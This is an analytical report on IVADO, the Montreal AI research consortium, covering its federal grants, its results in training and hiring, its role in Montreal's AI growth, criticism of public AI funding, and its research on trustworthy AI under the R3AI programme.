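# IVADO's record since 2016: researchers trained, Montreal's AI sector and responsible AI

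## 2016 to 2022: the first grant, the people it trained and Montreal's growth

IVADO is a Montreal consortium of universities that funds research and training in artificial intelligence (AI) and sets up joint projects between academics and companies. Université de Montréal and two neighbouring institutions, the engineering school Polytechnique Montréal and the business school HEC Montréal, founded it. It was originally called the Institute for Data Valorization; "valorization" in Quebec means putting research or data to practical use. In its early mission statement, IVADO promised to help build an economy around large-scale data processing and to train the next generations of data scientists.

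FF News' *National Bank and the IVADO Partner Up* dates IVADO's founding to 2015, while IVADO itself counts from September 2016, when its first federal grant arrived. According to IT World Canada, its founding industrial members were the electricity utility Hydro-Québec, the flight-simulator maker CAE, the telecommunications company Cogeco and the gas distributor Gaz Métro. Université Laval and McGill University became institutional partners only with a second federal grant, in 2023. By 2023-24 IVADO had five universities and 14 academic members.

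IVADO is easy to confuse with three other Montreal organisations. Mila, the Quebec AI Institute, is a machine learning research centre founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It is a member of IVADO, and Bengio was scientific director of both for years. IVADO Labs, a separate non-profit dating from 2017, builds AI systems for companies. Scale AI is an industry-led consortium that uses federal money to co-finance companies' AI projects, mainly on supply chains. IVADO itself has few employees (three at the start, 48 by 2023) and mostly distributes money to researchers and students at its member universities.

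IVADO's scientific programme joined machine learning and operations research. Machine learning fits a model to past data so that the model can predict or classify new cases. Operations research is the mathematics of making the best decision under constraints, such as routing trucks or scheduling crews. The two fields meet when an organisation must base a decision on a forecast. *Excellence, full steam ahead!*, IVADO's mid-term report for 2016 to 2020, describes, for example, how Emma Frejinger of Université de Montréal and her colleagues used machine learning to help the railway Canadian National configure trains and load containers. A trained model can also speed up an optimisation algorithm by replacing some of its slow calculations. Bengio, Andrea Lodi and Antoine Prouvost surveyed such methods in a paper that IVADO presents as its flagship. Lodi, an operations researcher at Polytechnique,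 was scientific co-director with Bengio.

Another reason for the pairing was that Montreal already had two established operations research centres, GERAD and CIRRELT, alongside Bengio's group. Both centres became founding members. The combination suited a funding competition that rewarded universities for their existing strengths.

### The rules of the Canada First fund

The federal budget of February 2014 created the Canada First Research Excellence Fund and set aside $1.5 billion for it over ten years. The fund awards seven-year grants to institutions, whereas most research programmes fund individual researchers or projects. The fund's *Evaluation of the Canada First Research Excellence Program (CFREF)* (2021) states explicitly that its purpose is to expand existing strengths, not to build a field from scratch. A good part of a winning university's later success was therefore already under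 way before the money came.

International panels assess each application, a selection board drawn from universities, business and elsewhere makes recommendations, and a steering committee of federal research officials decides. In the 2016 round, 13 of 29 applicants succeeded. Université de Montréal's winning proposal was titled "Data Serving Canadians: Deep Learning and Optimization for the Knowledge Revolution". The Government of Canada's *Canada First Research Excellence Fund* backgrounder lists its award as $93,562,000, the second largest of the round and $170,000 less than Dalhousie University's for ocean research.

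Winners may spend the money on students, postdoctoral researchers, technicians, equipment and competitions for research projects. Up to 25% of the grant may go to indirect costs such as buildings and administration. The grant may also pay professors' salaries, but a professor paid this way may not hold other funding from the federal research agencies. This rule is intended to push universities to find a lasting source of pay for the people they hire.

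The fund does not require matching money, but reviewers give credit for an applicant's ability to attract it, which explains why the announcement gave a figure much larger than the grant. HEC Montréal's *IVADO receives a $93.6 M grant from Canada First* (2016) put the total budget at $234.1 million, including $110.4 million from industrial partners and $30.1 million from the three founding institutions. The federal grant was 40% of the total. The largest share was company commitments, which the companies meant to spend on technology, training and knowledge transfer for their own needs. The total is best read as a plan, because commitments of this kind were slow to turn into cash. By March 2019, the winners of the 2016 round had, as a group, secured 49% of what their partners had promised and 31% of what their own institutions had promised. The evaluators added that some of the partner money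 in these totals benefited researchers who had nothing to do with the grants.

Spending also lagged. The same 13 winners had expected to use 38% of their grants by that date but had used 19%, because they spent much of the first year setting up committees and hiring staff. Some grantees obtained two-year extensions with no extra money. IVADO's seven-year grant also ran longer than seven years. IVADO wrote in its 2022-23 annual report that the grant would continue until the end of the following year.

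### What the mid-term figures count

IVADO's mid-term report is the fullest account of what the first grant paid for. In under four years, the consortium had made 423 awards, worth over $19 million, to 404 students and postdoctoral researchers. The average was about $45,000, but the awards were of very different kinds. There were 144 research initiation scholarships, which introduce students to research, while 63 awards supported graduate students and 59 supported postdoctoral researchers. The remaining 157 came through larger research projects and went to people at every level of study, but the report doesn't break them down further.

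The number of advanced researchers IVADO trained is known only as a range. At least 122 awards went to graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, as did an unknown number of the 157. A third of the awards were introductions to research, which may well have drawn students into the field but do not by themselves produce an AI researcher. IVADO also did not report whether the 404 went on to Montreal companies, foreign companies or universities, which is the most serious gap in the record for a programme with an economic purpose.

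The recruitment of professors is easier to judge. IVADO reported 27: 11 at Université de Montréal and eight each at Polytechnique and HEC. Hiring picked up as the grant went on, and IVADO (2020) counted ten professors as joining in 2019. The five universities that won the fund's first round, in 2015, had recruited 57 between them at the same stage, or about 11 each. IVADO did better than that average even after allowing for its larger grant. However, 39% of the recruits at those five universities had come from inside the institution, and IVADO gave no such split for its own. The universities also deserve part of the credit for IVADO's posts, because the salary rule meant they had to pay much of the long-term cost. Still, these 27 posts are probably the most lasting thing the grant helped to fund, since a professor may teach and supervise for decades.

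The training figure, "more than 9,000 person-days", measures the volume of training, counting each day that one person attended as one. It could mean 9,000 people at a one-day workshop or 1,800 at a five-day school. IVADO ran 29 schools and workshops, including five editions of a deep learning school with Mila, and offered four online courses. The same report's figure of 45,000 professionals is a four-year target for a joint programme with Scale AI, not a count of people who had already taken a course.

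IVADO also counted 2,639 scientific publications, already above its goal for 2023, but did not explain which papers qualified. Most of the more than 1,400 scientists in its community had other grants, so IVADO did not necessarily fund a paper just because an affiliated professor wrote it. The 69 fundamental research projects it funded directly give a better sense of the scale of its own research funding. They were worth $12.4 million and involved more than 140 students and postdoctoral researchers.

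Around the half-way mark, IVADO had reached or exceeded 41 of its 45 goals for 2023. It offered this as evidence that it had performed beyond expectations, but the result may equally show that the goals were low, or that a Montreal consortium would have exceeded them anyway because of the worldwide boom in AI. If IVADO spent its money at about the same pace as the other winners, it met most of its seven-year goals with well under half of the grant, which is hard to explain by the grant alone. The fund's evaluators also had doubts about such scorecards, and recommended that applicants spell out what a grant should achieve and choose indicators specific to it.

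The later totals do not cover the whole life of the grant. By March 2023, IVADO had made 570 awards since 2016 and given $42.6 million in research support through grants and scholarships. That was 147 more awards than at mid-term. If both reports count the same things, IVADO made awards after mid-term at roughly half its earlier rate. The 51 new scholarships of 2022-23 came to $1,279,000, or about $25,000 each. At the time of the 2021 evaluation, the fund did not ask its winners for an end-of-grant report. The evaluators recommended that it do so, so that each university would have to document results over the full term.

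### Who paid for the 44 chairs

The count of research chairs in IVADO's mid-term report shows how hard it is to say what IVADO caused. A research chair is a post, usually for a fixed term, that gives a professor money and time for research. IVADO reported "44 new research chairs created" on one page and "44 chairs earned in 3 years" on another. The sources of the money show that "earned" is more accurate.

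| Type of chair | Number | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Canada CIFAR AI Chairs | 19 | Federal government, through the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy |
| Industrial and institutional chairs | 13 | Companies and institutions |
| Canada Research Chairs | 8 | Federal government, through a separate programme |
| FRQ-IVADO chairs | 3 | Quebec's research fund (FRQ) and IVADO |
| Canada Excellence Research Chair | 1 | Federal government, through a separate programme |

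The largest group of chairs belongs to CIFAR, a research institute in Toronto that runs the federal government's 2017 AI strategy. In its evaluation of CIFAR for 2016 to 2021, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal industry department, treated that strategy as a contribution separate from CIFAR's core funding. The strategy has no connection with the Canada First fund. Other federal programmes accounted for 28 of the 44 chairs, and three chairs carried IVADO's name. Polytechnique Montréal's *Appointments to three FRQ-IVADO research chairs for diversity and equity* (2019) announced a combined budget of $1.5 million for those three. IVADO shared the programme with the provincial fund.

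The three have produced a lot for what they cost. Margarida Carvalho's chair at Université de Montréal has produced 30 publications and a method for assigning pupils to schools that gives priority to siblings and is being field-tested in Chile. Aurélie Labbe at HEC studies road safety, including drivers' phone use in Montreal. Foutse Khomh at Polytechnique works on quality assurance for machine-learning software and has brought in $2.3 million in further grants.

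IVADO could fairly argue that the other 41 chairs are also relevant to its record. A large research grant makes a university a more attractive place to hold a chair, and a professor hired with IVADO's help may later win one from another funder. The fund's evaluators accepted this kind of influence in general but concluded that nobody could measure it exactly. But if one organisation is credited with all 44 chairs, the same chairs will be credited to several organisations when CIFAR and the other programmes publish their own counts.

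### Montreal's rise and its causes

IVADO reported that enrolment grew by 80% at Université de Montréal, 79% at HEC and 68% at Polytechnique between 2016 and 2019. The percentages come without starting numbers and appear under a heading about attracting international students, so they may cover only foreign students. They are good evidence that the three schools expanded their teaching, but weak evidence of why, because student interest in AI also rose far beyond Montreal in those years.

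IVADO made two stronger claims. One was that its founding campus had become one of the three most successful universities in the world in "digital intelligence", its umbrella term for data science, machine learning and operations research. It cited no ranking to support this. A 2019 count of papers at two leading machine-learning conferences placed Mila thirty-fifth among universities and companies, with the University of Toronto twenty-third and Google first. The count is narrow, since it leaves out operations research, but it gives some reason to doubt the top-three claim.

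IVADO also described its grant as the starting point of Montreal's emergence as a world leader, and added that governments, companies and venture capital firms had put nearly $2 billion into the sector since 2016. It gave no breakdown. Because the total includes government spending, part of it came from other public decisions, some of which had their own causes. IVADO made the two statements together, but they do not amount to an argument that the grant led to the investment.

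The order of events gives the claim some initial support. *Reconfiguration des liens de collaboration entre acteurs industriels et universitaires* (Senneville-Robert, 2021), a master's thesis on the AI clusters of Montreal and Toronto, reconstructs that order from newspapers and twelve interviews. The federal grant came in September 2016, and Google announced a Montreal laboratory in November. In January 2017 Microsoft bought Maluuba, a start-up that had just moved to the city from Ontario, and turned it into a branch of Microsoft Research. Facebook and DeepMind, a Google subsidiary, followed in autumn 2017, and Samsung in 2018.

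The choice of directors points to a different cause. Google chose Hugo Larochelle, a former student of Bengio's, to lead its laboratory. Samsung chose Simon Lacoste-Julien, who had left a career in France to join Bengio. Facebook and DeepMind chose Joëlle Pineau and Doina Precup, both members of Mila and professors at McGill, which was not one of IVADO's founding universities at the time. The companies were following particular researchers, who were concentrated around Mila. Two months was also very little time for a grant to have changed anything, though news of it may have helped confirm a decision Google was already considering.

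Bengio's group was much older than IVADO. It had developed in Université de Montréal's department of computer science and operations research, and for about a decade before 2014 Bengio had taken part in a CIFAR programme on neural networks with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, the other two leading figures in deep learning. CIFAR's support for AI dates back to 1983 (Hemmadi, *Canada bet big on a national AI strategy. Is it paying off?*, 2022). After Hinton's team in Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a deep neural network in 2012, large technology companies began to compete for the few people who knew how to build one. Guy Breton, then rector of Université de Montréal, said in 2016 that the federal money would let the university "build on our head start" (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Minister Bibeau announces $213,187,000 to transform research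 at Université de Montréal*, 2016).

In March 2017 the federal government added the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, with $125 million for research chairs and for three institutes: Mila, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton. By early 2022 it had helped to pay for 109 chairs across the country. Google and Microsoft had already come to Montreal before the strategy began, but it explains much of what happened afterwards. Mila became an independent non-profit that united the machine-learning researchers of Université de Montréal and McGill. It grew from nine professors in 2018 to 64 in 2020, of whom 38 held CIFAR chairs. Senneville-Robert's thesis treats Mila as the anchor of the Montreal cluster, and IVADO chiefly as a body that trains people and puts academics and companies in touch.

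Quebec gave $53 million of its own to Scale AI, and Hemmadi reported significant provincial funding for each of the three national institutes. The Caisse de dépôt et placement, which manages Quebec's public pension money, opened an incubator with Mila for about 20 start-ups at a time. IVADO thanked the provincial economy ministry and the FRQ for their support.

From early 2019, a former textile factory in the Mile-Ex district housed Mila, IVADO, the research arms of Facebook, the Royal Bank of Canada and the French defence company Thales, and Element AI, a start-up that Bengio had co-founded. IVADO listed this 100,000-square-foot hub among the results of investment in the sector. Microsoft's researchers were less than 300 metres away, while Google and DeepMind chose the city centre. Proximity makes collaboration easier, and two IVADO staff members told Senneville-Robert that an unusual willingness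 to collaborate set Montreal apart. However, collaboration is IVADO's own purpose, and one of them called it Montreal's "pitch".

Comparison with other Canadian cities, the closest available test, suggests that IVADO's grant was not the decisive cause of Montreal's AI growth. Montreal, Toronto and Edmonton all had a famous research group before the boom and federal AI money after it, but only Montreal had IVADO. Toronto had Hinton and, from 2017, the Vector Institute, but its own Canada First grant was for regenerative medicine. It still had more than 210 AI start-ups in 2018, compared with about 120 in Montreal, roughly in line with the sizes of the two economies. Edmonton, far smaller than either, won a DeepMind laboratory in July 2017 because Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, worked there.

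Montreal did stand out in one respect, its number of corporate research laboratories. It had 14 in 2018, compared with Toronto's ten, although its economic output was about half of Toronto's. This is consistent with Montreal's advantage being in research, and IVADO's scholarships and professorships will have helped maintain the supply of people those laboratories wanted to hire. How much they helped is unknown, since what mainly attracted the laboratories was already in Montreal.

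IVADO has a stronger claim to credit for Scale AI. According to Senneville-Robert, the consortium grew directly out of a partnership between IVADO and the University of Waterloo, and in February 2018 it won a place in the federal "superclusters" programme, with $230 million of the $950 million available. Scale AI's focus on supply chains drew on the operations research that distinguished IVADO from Mila. Without IVADO, the bid would probably not have taken that form or been run from Montreal. The money was for industry, and companies were expected to match it dollar for dollar.

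## Since 2019: the dispute over public money and who benefits

By early 2019, Quebec and Ottawa had committed hundreds of millions of dollars to AI in Montreal. That March, IRIS, a Quebec institute that studies social and economic policy, warned that the public might see little of the benefit. Its *Financer l'intelligence artificielle, quelles retombées économiques et sociales pour le Québec ?* (Lomazzi, Lavoie-Moore and Gélinas, 2019) begins with the forecasts behind the spending. A government advisory council of business people had predicted that AI would matter as much to Quebec as hydroelectricity did in the 1960s, citing the highest of the forecasts published by the consulting firms PwC and Accenture.

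PwC expected AI to add 14% to world output by 2030. Another firm, Tractica, estimated potential AI revenue in 2025 at about 1/400 of PwC's figure. Comparing the two exaggerates the disagreement, because a technology can add far more to an economy than its makers earn by selling it. But Lomazzi and colleagues also pointed out that nobody had shown how much of a worldwide gain would reach Quebec, and that objection holds whichever forecast is right.

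Critics expected much of the gain to go to large technology companies, which had bought 216 AI start-ups by February 2018. A company that buys a start-up only after it has proved itself avoids paying for early research, which public money funds. The buyer may then patent the results and charge others to use them. The public had no guaranteed access to the knowledge it had financed. Google or Facebook could reuse code and data that Quebec's universities made public, while keeping their own closed. Quebec companies can use open research too, so the complaint is really that the large companies don't share in return.

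IRIS also doubted that the sector would ever manage without the state, because the government's advisers wanted the state to buy AI systems as well as pay for their development. The institute wrongly called IVADO's grant a record for a university, since the Canada First Research Excellence Fund had made a $114 million award the year before. Its total of over $1.5 billion for research and technology transfer also appears too high, because it seems to include the whole federal superclusters programme, and most of that money went to clusters other than Scale AI.

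### Advisers and recipients

Colleret and Gingras (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in Quebec*, examined who had directed the public money. Both study the history and sociology of science at the Université du Québec à Montréal, which is not a member of IVADO. They added up the financial support for AI in Quebec that governments and public bodies had announced since 2016.

| Recipient | Announced support ($ million) |
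|---|---|
| Scale AI | 290.0 |
| Mila | 144.0 |
| Element AI | 137.0 |
| IVADO and IVADO Labs | 129.5 |
| Smaller programmes and one other company | 259.8 |
| Total | 960.3 |

IVADO and IVADO Labs account for about 13% of the total. Most of their share is IVADO's first federal grant, and most of the rest is $35 million that Quebec's 2019 budget gave IVADO Labs for projects with companies. The total includes $8 million in loans and $99 million that the Caisse de dépôt, Quebec's public pension manager, invested in Element AI, so taxpayers did not give all of it away. Without the money for individual companies, the total falls to $820 million and the share of IVADO and IVADO Labs rises to 16%.

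Colleret and Gingras also compared these sums with ordinary research funding. In 2019 Quebec gave IVADO, IVADO Labs, Mila and Scale AI just over $80 million in total, about $20 million more than the entire budget of the provincial fund for natural sciences and engineering. Part of the AI money was meant to help companies adopt the technology, so the two budgets did not serve entirely the same purpose.

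To see who ran these organisations, they collected the names of board members and government advisers from public web pages as of September 2019. They then drew a map linking any two people who sat on the same body. Of the 88 people on the map, Yoshua Bengio had links to 77. Hélène Desmarais, a businesswoman who chaired the boards of IVADO Labs and HEC Montréal and co-chaired Scale AI, had links to 43. Andrea Lodi, Bengio's scientific co-director at IVADO and a co-founder of IVADO Labs, had 42, and IVADO's director general, Gilles Savard, had 36.

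The map is good evidence of overlap but weaker evidence of influence, because anyone who joins a large committee gains many links, however little they say in its meetings. Without a similar map of another industry, such as aerospace, it is also hard to know whether the overlap in AI was unusual. And because Colleret and Gingras treated IVADO and IVADO Labs as one organisation, the map cannot show how independent the two were of each other.

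The overlap matters most where people who advised on spending also stood to gain from it. In 2017 Quebec set aside $100 million for AI in Montreal and created a committee to plan the sector's development. Its co-chairs were Guy Breton, then rector of Université de Montréal, and Pierre Boivin, head of the investment firm Claridge. Boivin became chairman of Mila's board about two months later. Six of the committee's members and observers had posts at Mila, and four had posts at IVADO or IVADO Labs. In 2018 the committee recommended $80 million for Mila and continued support for IVADO and Scale AI. According to Colleret and Gingras, this advice favoured everyone on the committee except two senior civil servants.

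They did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. The conflict-of-interest statute they cited applies only to public office holders, and the members' other positions were public knowledge. In such a small field, a government would struggle to find experts with no stake in the outcome. The usual safeguard is outside review, which IVADO's federal grant received. The charge of self-interested advice therefore applies much more to Quebec's spending, including the $35 million for IVADO Labs, than to the federal grant that created IVADO.

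### Tax credits and unpublished accounts

The total of $960.3 million leaves out tax credits. Since 1987 Quebec has refunded part of what companies spend on research contracts with universities. According to Colleret and Gingras, the credit is worth 14 to 30% of the spending, so a company that signs a $200,000 contract gets back $28,000 to $60,000. They thought this partly explained why more than 80 companies had become partners of IVADO, but did not say how many had claimed it. The credit is open to every industry, not only AI, but it means that part of what a company appears to contribute to a project is public money.

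Colleret and Gingras also tried to find out how the new non-profits were spending their funds. Federal law requires non-profits that solicit funds and receive more than $10,000 of public money in a year to file financial reports that the public can consult. As of 2020, neither IVADO Labs nor Scale AI had filed any since 2017. Quebec's economy ministry had copies but refused to release them because they contained "strategic commercial information". IVADO Labs also stated on its website that the Canada First fund supported it, which made it unclear how much of IVADO's grant it received.

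Commercial secrecy is a reasonable ground for withholding a client's name or a project's details, but a poor one for withholding an organisation's total income and spending when much of the income is public money. IVADO itself was more open, publishing a mid-term report and annual reports.

Mila's public accounts show that it received about $14.5 million from governments in the year to March 2019 and $458,000 from industry sponsorships and research contracts. The private contribution was small for an institute that presented itself as a place where companies and researchers meet, though Mila had been independent for less than two years.

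### Federal money across Canada

Ana Brandusescu, a researcher at McGill, did a similar analysis of federal spending. For *Politique et financement de l'intelligence artificielle au Canada* (2021), she searched the government's database of grants and contributions for terms such as "machine learning" and found 1,322 awards between 2007 and 2020, worth $1.1 billion. About 72% of the money went to for-profit organisations, 16% to non-profits and charities, and 13% to universities.

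The 72% depends heavily on how she classified Scale AI. She must have counted it as a company, because its $229.8 million award is larger than her total for all non-profits. This is defensible, since Scale AI passes money on to companies. But it is legally a non-profit, and without it the for-profit share falls to 51%. Her data also seem to understate research funding. The list of the ten largest recipients shows $28 million for Université de Montréal, less than a third of IVADO's grant, and omits CIFAR's money for the 2017 national strategy.

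Her evidence that the money went to few recipients is stronger. Four recipients together received 64% of it: Scale AI, the antibody company AbCellera, a digital technology supercluster in British Columbia, and CAE, one of IVADO's founding industrial members. CAE's $150 million came directly from the federal industry department. Quebec organisations received 43% of the total.

Hemmadi (2021), in *Federal funding for Canada's big AI push flows to small group*, put these findings to the organisations concerned. Elissa Strome, who ran the national strategy at CIFAR, answered that Montreal, Toronto and Edmonton already had a critical mass of expertise. This is a fair reason for placing research institutes there, but it also describes what Brandusescu objected to, that earlier funding keeps attracting more. She wanted organisations that receive large sums, which would have included IVADO Labs,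 to publish annual reports or quarterly budgets, with protection for trade secrets.

### Element AI

The critics' main example of badly spent public money is Element AI, which Bengio and several partners founded in October 2016. In 2017 it raised more than $130 million, all from private investors, including Microsoft, Intel, Nvidia and Tencent. The federal government lent it $5 million in 2018. In September 2019 it raised another $200 million, about two-thirds of it from the public sector, with $99 million from the Caisse and $33 million from the Quebec government. The largest private investor, the consulting firm McKinsey, put in about $19 million. Colleret and Gingras took the shift to public money as a sign that private investors were losing confidence, and said the company still had no product to sell.

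In November 2020 the American software company ServiceNow agreed to buy Element AI for about $230 million, down from an estimated value of over $600 million a year earlier. *Challenging Privatization in Governance by AI* (Brandusescu, 2025) gives the price in Canadian dollars, but Colleret and Gingras do not state a currency, and the price may have been in US dollars. According to Hemmadi, the governments recovered what they had put in. If so, the public did not lose the $137 million that Colleret and Gingras counted as support for Element AI, but it took a large risk, and Quebec lost the independent AI company it had hoped to build.

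The sale only partly fits IRIS's warning. Lomazzi and colleagues had expected large technology companies to buy the most promising start-ups, but Element AI was struggling when ServiceNow bought it at a discount. Some of its employees later founded new companies, so part of its expertise may have remained in Montreal.

IVADO's main connection with Element AI was Bengio, who also sat on the company's board. None of the public investments that Colleret and Gingras list passed through IVADO, so the case is better evidence of the Caisse's and the Quebec government's judgement than of how IVADO used its grant. For IVADO, the narrower issue is how a publicly funded research organisation should handle its leaders' business interests.

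Brandusescu sees a similar danger in the $240 million that Ottawa announced in December 2024 for Cohere, a Canadian developer of large language models. She wants governments to attach conditions, goals and performance targets to such investments. Conditions on ownership might have kept Element AI Canadian-owned, but they might also have put off the only buyer and made it harder for the public investors to get their money back.

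### Whether the money changed what companies did

The federal government's own evaluations are more favourable. The evaluation of the Canada First Research Excellence Fund found no serious weaknesses in how universities managed their grants. But the evaluation team included staff of the federal agency that manages the fund, and its detailed case studies covered only the five grants awarded in 2015, not IVADO's. The evaluators also shared one of IRIS's worries, because universities' plans for continuing the work after seven years were mostly about finding other funding. IVADO continued its work with a second, larger grant from the same fund.

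Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025) covers Mila and Scale AI but not IVADO. It does examine whether companies needed the money. Among organisations that received AI funding through Scale AI and the other federal clusters, 38% said they would not have gone ahead with their projects without it. Most of the others said they would have done less, or done it later. Recipients have good reason to call a subsidy essential, so the true share may be lower than 38%. Even if that figure is accurate, most of the projects would have happened in some form.

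Job creation was also modest. Project reports had forecast 562 new jobs by 2025-26, while the evaluators estimated from their survey that the 45 projects had created 162 so far. They blamed delays for the slow progress. But they found that the clusters had met or exceeded the requirement to match federal money with industry money.

In its mid-term report, IVADO counted 273 collaborative projects with 135 companies, worth over $48 million. By 2025, it claimed more than 325 companies and $180 million. The mid-term figures average about two projects per company and $176,000 per project, which is roughly four times IVADO's average award to students and postdoctoral researchers. A typical project of that size could pay a small research team for about a year, but could not turn its results into a finished product.

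These totals measure how much work IVADO arranged, so a project that fails adds as much as one that saves a company millions. Some of the money is public, since collaborative projects usually have public co-funding and the company may also claim a tax credit. The totals also don't show who owns the results. To answer IRIS's complaint about access, IVADO would need to publish how many projects gave the company exclusive rights and how many left the results free for others to use. The best sign of value in the figures is that companies did two projects on average, since a company is unlikely to come back if it gained nothing the first time.

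### The comparison with nanotechnology

Colleret and Gingras thought that governments had already been through a similar wave of enthusiasm with nanotechnology. In the early 2000s, its promoters had also promised a revolution, and Quebec had set up NanoQuébec to take part in it. By 2015 the word "nanotechnology" had lost its appeal, and NanoQuébec changed its name to Prima Québec. Colleret and Gingras expected enthusiasm for AI to cool soon in the same way, leaving some useful applications but nothing close to what its promoters had promised. They also criticised Quebec for betting so heavily on deep learning, which is only one branch of AI.

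This forecast was wrong. AI has become far more capable and more widely used since 2020, and the large language models behind much of that growth are deep learning systems. Demand for computing power rose so much that Ottawa committed $2 billion to it in 2024. Quebec's advisers, whatever their interests, had backed the right technology, as had the panels that chose IVADO's proposal in 2016.

The evidence supports the critics more strongly on the question of who gains from AI. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, American companies dominate purchases of Canadian AI patents and other intellectual property, and many Canadian companies sell theirs or move abroad. Foreign investors supplied 62% of venture capital in 2022-23. Canada's share of the world's most elite AI researchers fell from 10% in 2019 to 3% in 2022, because other countries expanded faster. This is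 the outcome that IRIS had feared, although the figures are national and do not show what happened to the results of IVADO's projects.

Colleret and Gingras also argued that Quebec, which produces about 1% of the world's scientific publications, should make sure it can use the other 99%. Canada has been weak at this. In 2024 only 4.7% of Canadian companies had adopted AI, ranking the country 28th in the OECD. Low adoption is a reason to doubt that research spending alone will bring economic benefits. It is also an argument for IVADO's training and company projects, which are more likely than another large investment in a single start-up to help ordinary businesses use AI.

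## Research on trustworthy AI, from the Montreal Declaration to the second grant

Businesses and public bodies have good reason to hesitate to use AI they cannot trust, and Montreal's universities began working on that problem early. In November 2017, Université de Montréal opened a public consultation on the ethics of AI, led by the philosopher Marc-Antoine Dilhac. It published the result, the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, in December 2018.

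The Declaration contains ten principles on matters such as privacy, fairness, caution and the environment. Under these principles, when an AI system makes a decision that affects a person's life, quality of life or reputation, that person should be able to get a justification in language they understand. The principles also state that only a human being may decide to kill. Individuals and organisations can sign the Declaration, but it has no legal force.

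Marie-Josée Hébert, who chaired IVADO's board and was also Université de Montréal's vice-rector for research, wrote in its mid-term report that IVADO supported the Montreal Declaration and "even helped to write" it. She did not say who helped or with which passages. Since the university led both the Declaration and IVADO, she probably meant that researchers in IVADO's community took part, not that IVADO itself shaped the text.

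Lomazzi and colleagues at IRIS objected in 2019 that talk of ethics was taking the place of binding law. A company that signs a list of principles improves its reputation and risks little if it breaks them. The best reply is that legislators need to know what they want before they can draft a law, and a public consultation helps them find out. Quebec's later privacy reform gives this reply some support. Since September 2023, an organisation that makes a fully automated decision about someone must tell them so and, if asked, explain the main reasons. But Europe already had similar rules, so the Declaration may have had little influence on the reform. The objection is stronger at the federal level, where the government's 2022 AI bill lapsed in January 2025.

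### Reliability research under the first grant

DEEL ("DEpendable Explainable Learning"), a more technical project between France and Quebec, aimed to make it possible to certify machine-learning systems for aircraft, cars and trains. IVADO described it as a $35 million project with 20 researchers and 12 "industries", presumably companies. IVADO did not give its own share of the cost, but the total is more than a third of its entire first grant, so others almost certainly paid most of it.

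Neural networks are difficult to certify because they derive their rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. An inspector can check the code of conventional flight software against a written specification, but an engineer may test a neural network on thousands of runway images without knowing how it will respond to the next one.

DEEL's researchers in Toulouse worked on a partial solution that limits how much a network's output can change when its input changes. Suppose a network gives each image a score and reports a runway whenever the score is above zero. Engineers build it so that the score can never change by more than the image does, measured across all the pixels. If an image scores 0.5, no alteration smaller than 0.5 can reduce the score to zero and reverse the answer. The engineers therefore get a guarantee for that image without trying every possible alteration.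 The guarantee covers only small changes, and it does not show that the original answer was correct or that the network will recognise a runway under snow.

Foutse Khomh, who holds one of the three FRQ-IVADO chairs, studies under-specification, which occurs when several models fit the training data equally well but behave differently in use. Standard tests cannot distinguish these models, so developers also need tests that imitate the conditions of use. Khomh's team also helped create a benchmark of threats with the industry consortium MLCommons, developed design tools for the aircraft maker Bombardier, and found flaws in code generated by GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant. IVADO credits the chair with 52 publications. The Bombardier tools are better evidence of practical value than the publication count, although IVADO did not report how much time or money they saved.

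In slides for IVADO's *R3AI Research Regroupements Forum* (2024), Michaël Chassé of the Montreal hospital CHUM compared a neural network with logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method, for identifying potential organ donors. The neural network found 84% of the potential donors and logistic regression found 83%. Both correctly ruled out about 94% of the other patients. The margins of error overlap almost completely, so a hospital could choose logistic regression, which is easier to explain, and lose very little accuracy.

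Even with these good scores, staff would have a lot of checking to do. If one patient in 100 were a potential donor, a model with this accuracy would raise about seven false alarms for every donor it found. That may be acceptable when missing a donor can lead to deaths, but hospitals would need more than accuracy figures to decide.

### The second grant and its three aims

On 28 April 2023 the federal government awarded IVADO $124.5 million, about 9% of the $1.4 billion it divided among 11 university programmes. Polytechnique Montréal's *Canada First Research Excellence Fund announces major new investment in artificial intelligence* (2023) put the total budget at half a billion dollars over seven years. IVADO's brochure *Moteur d'une IA robuste, raisonnante et responsable* gives a higher figure of $570.5 million, of which $446 million is to come from the universities and about 150 other partners.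 The federal share of that higher total is 22%, compared with 40% under the first grant. The plan therefore depends even more on contributions promised by partners, which were slow to turn into cash last time.

The Canada First Research Excellence Fund's public description of the grant, in *Université de Montréal*, names IVADO Labs as the programme's leader. It also calls the leader the university's research and transfer institute, which is IVADO, not IVADO Labs. The name is probably a slip, but an unfortunate one, given the earlier confusion over how much federal money IVADO Labs received.

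The new programme is called R3AI, for "robust, reasoning and responsible" AI. A robust system keeps working when conditions change. A model usually performs well on new cases that resemble its training data, but it can fail badly on cases that do not, which researchers call "out-of-distribution". IVADO's environmental researchers, for example, want models that can identify plants in Canada's boreal and temperate forests as well as in the tropical forests of Panama and Brazil.

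Polytechnique Montréal said that "reasoning" AI should be explainable, causal and modular. A causal model separates what produces an effect from what merely accompanies it, so it can predict what will happen if someone intervenes. A modular model has parts that engineers can check or replace separately. IVADO's supply-chain researchers are willing to accept slightly less efficient plans if the plans are more stable and easier for a manager to understand.

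This part of the programme is the most dated. IVADO wrote in its brochure that AI could not understand the world or explain its decisions, and its chief executive, Luc Vinet, has acknowledged that the plan predates the major language models. Those models now reason far better and can produce an explanation for any answer on request. It remains an open problem whether the explanation matches the process that produced the answer.

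"Responsible" is the broadest of the three. It covers job losses, the environmental impact of computing, and discrimination that a system picks up from its training data. It also covers who takes part in the research, and IVADO has committed to working with Indigenous peoples and other under-represented groups.

### Ten research groups

IVADO divided most of this agenda among ten groups, which it calls regroupements. Each brings together several universities and disciplines around one theme. IVADO appointed 35 co-leaders in March 2024, and by the launch that autumn the groups had 176 co-leaders and researchers (IVADO, 2024).

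| Regroupement | Main work |
|---|---|
| AI and neuroscience | A general model of brain activity and behaviour |
| Machine learning | AI agents that can deal with people and other agents |
| Natural language processing | Language models for specialised fields and Indigenous languages |
| Implementation and responsible governance | Rules, methods and tools for trustworthy applications |
| Ethics, diversity and Indigenous engagement | The social effects of AI, in partnership with affected communities |
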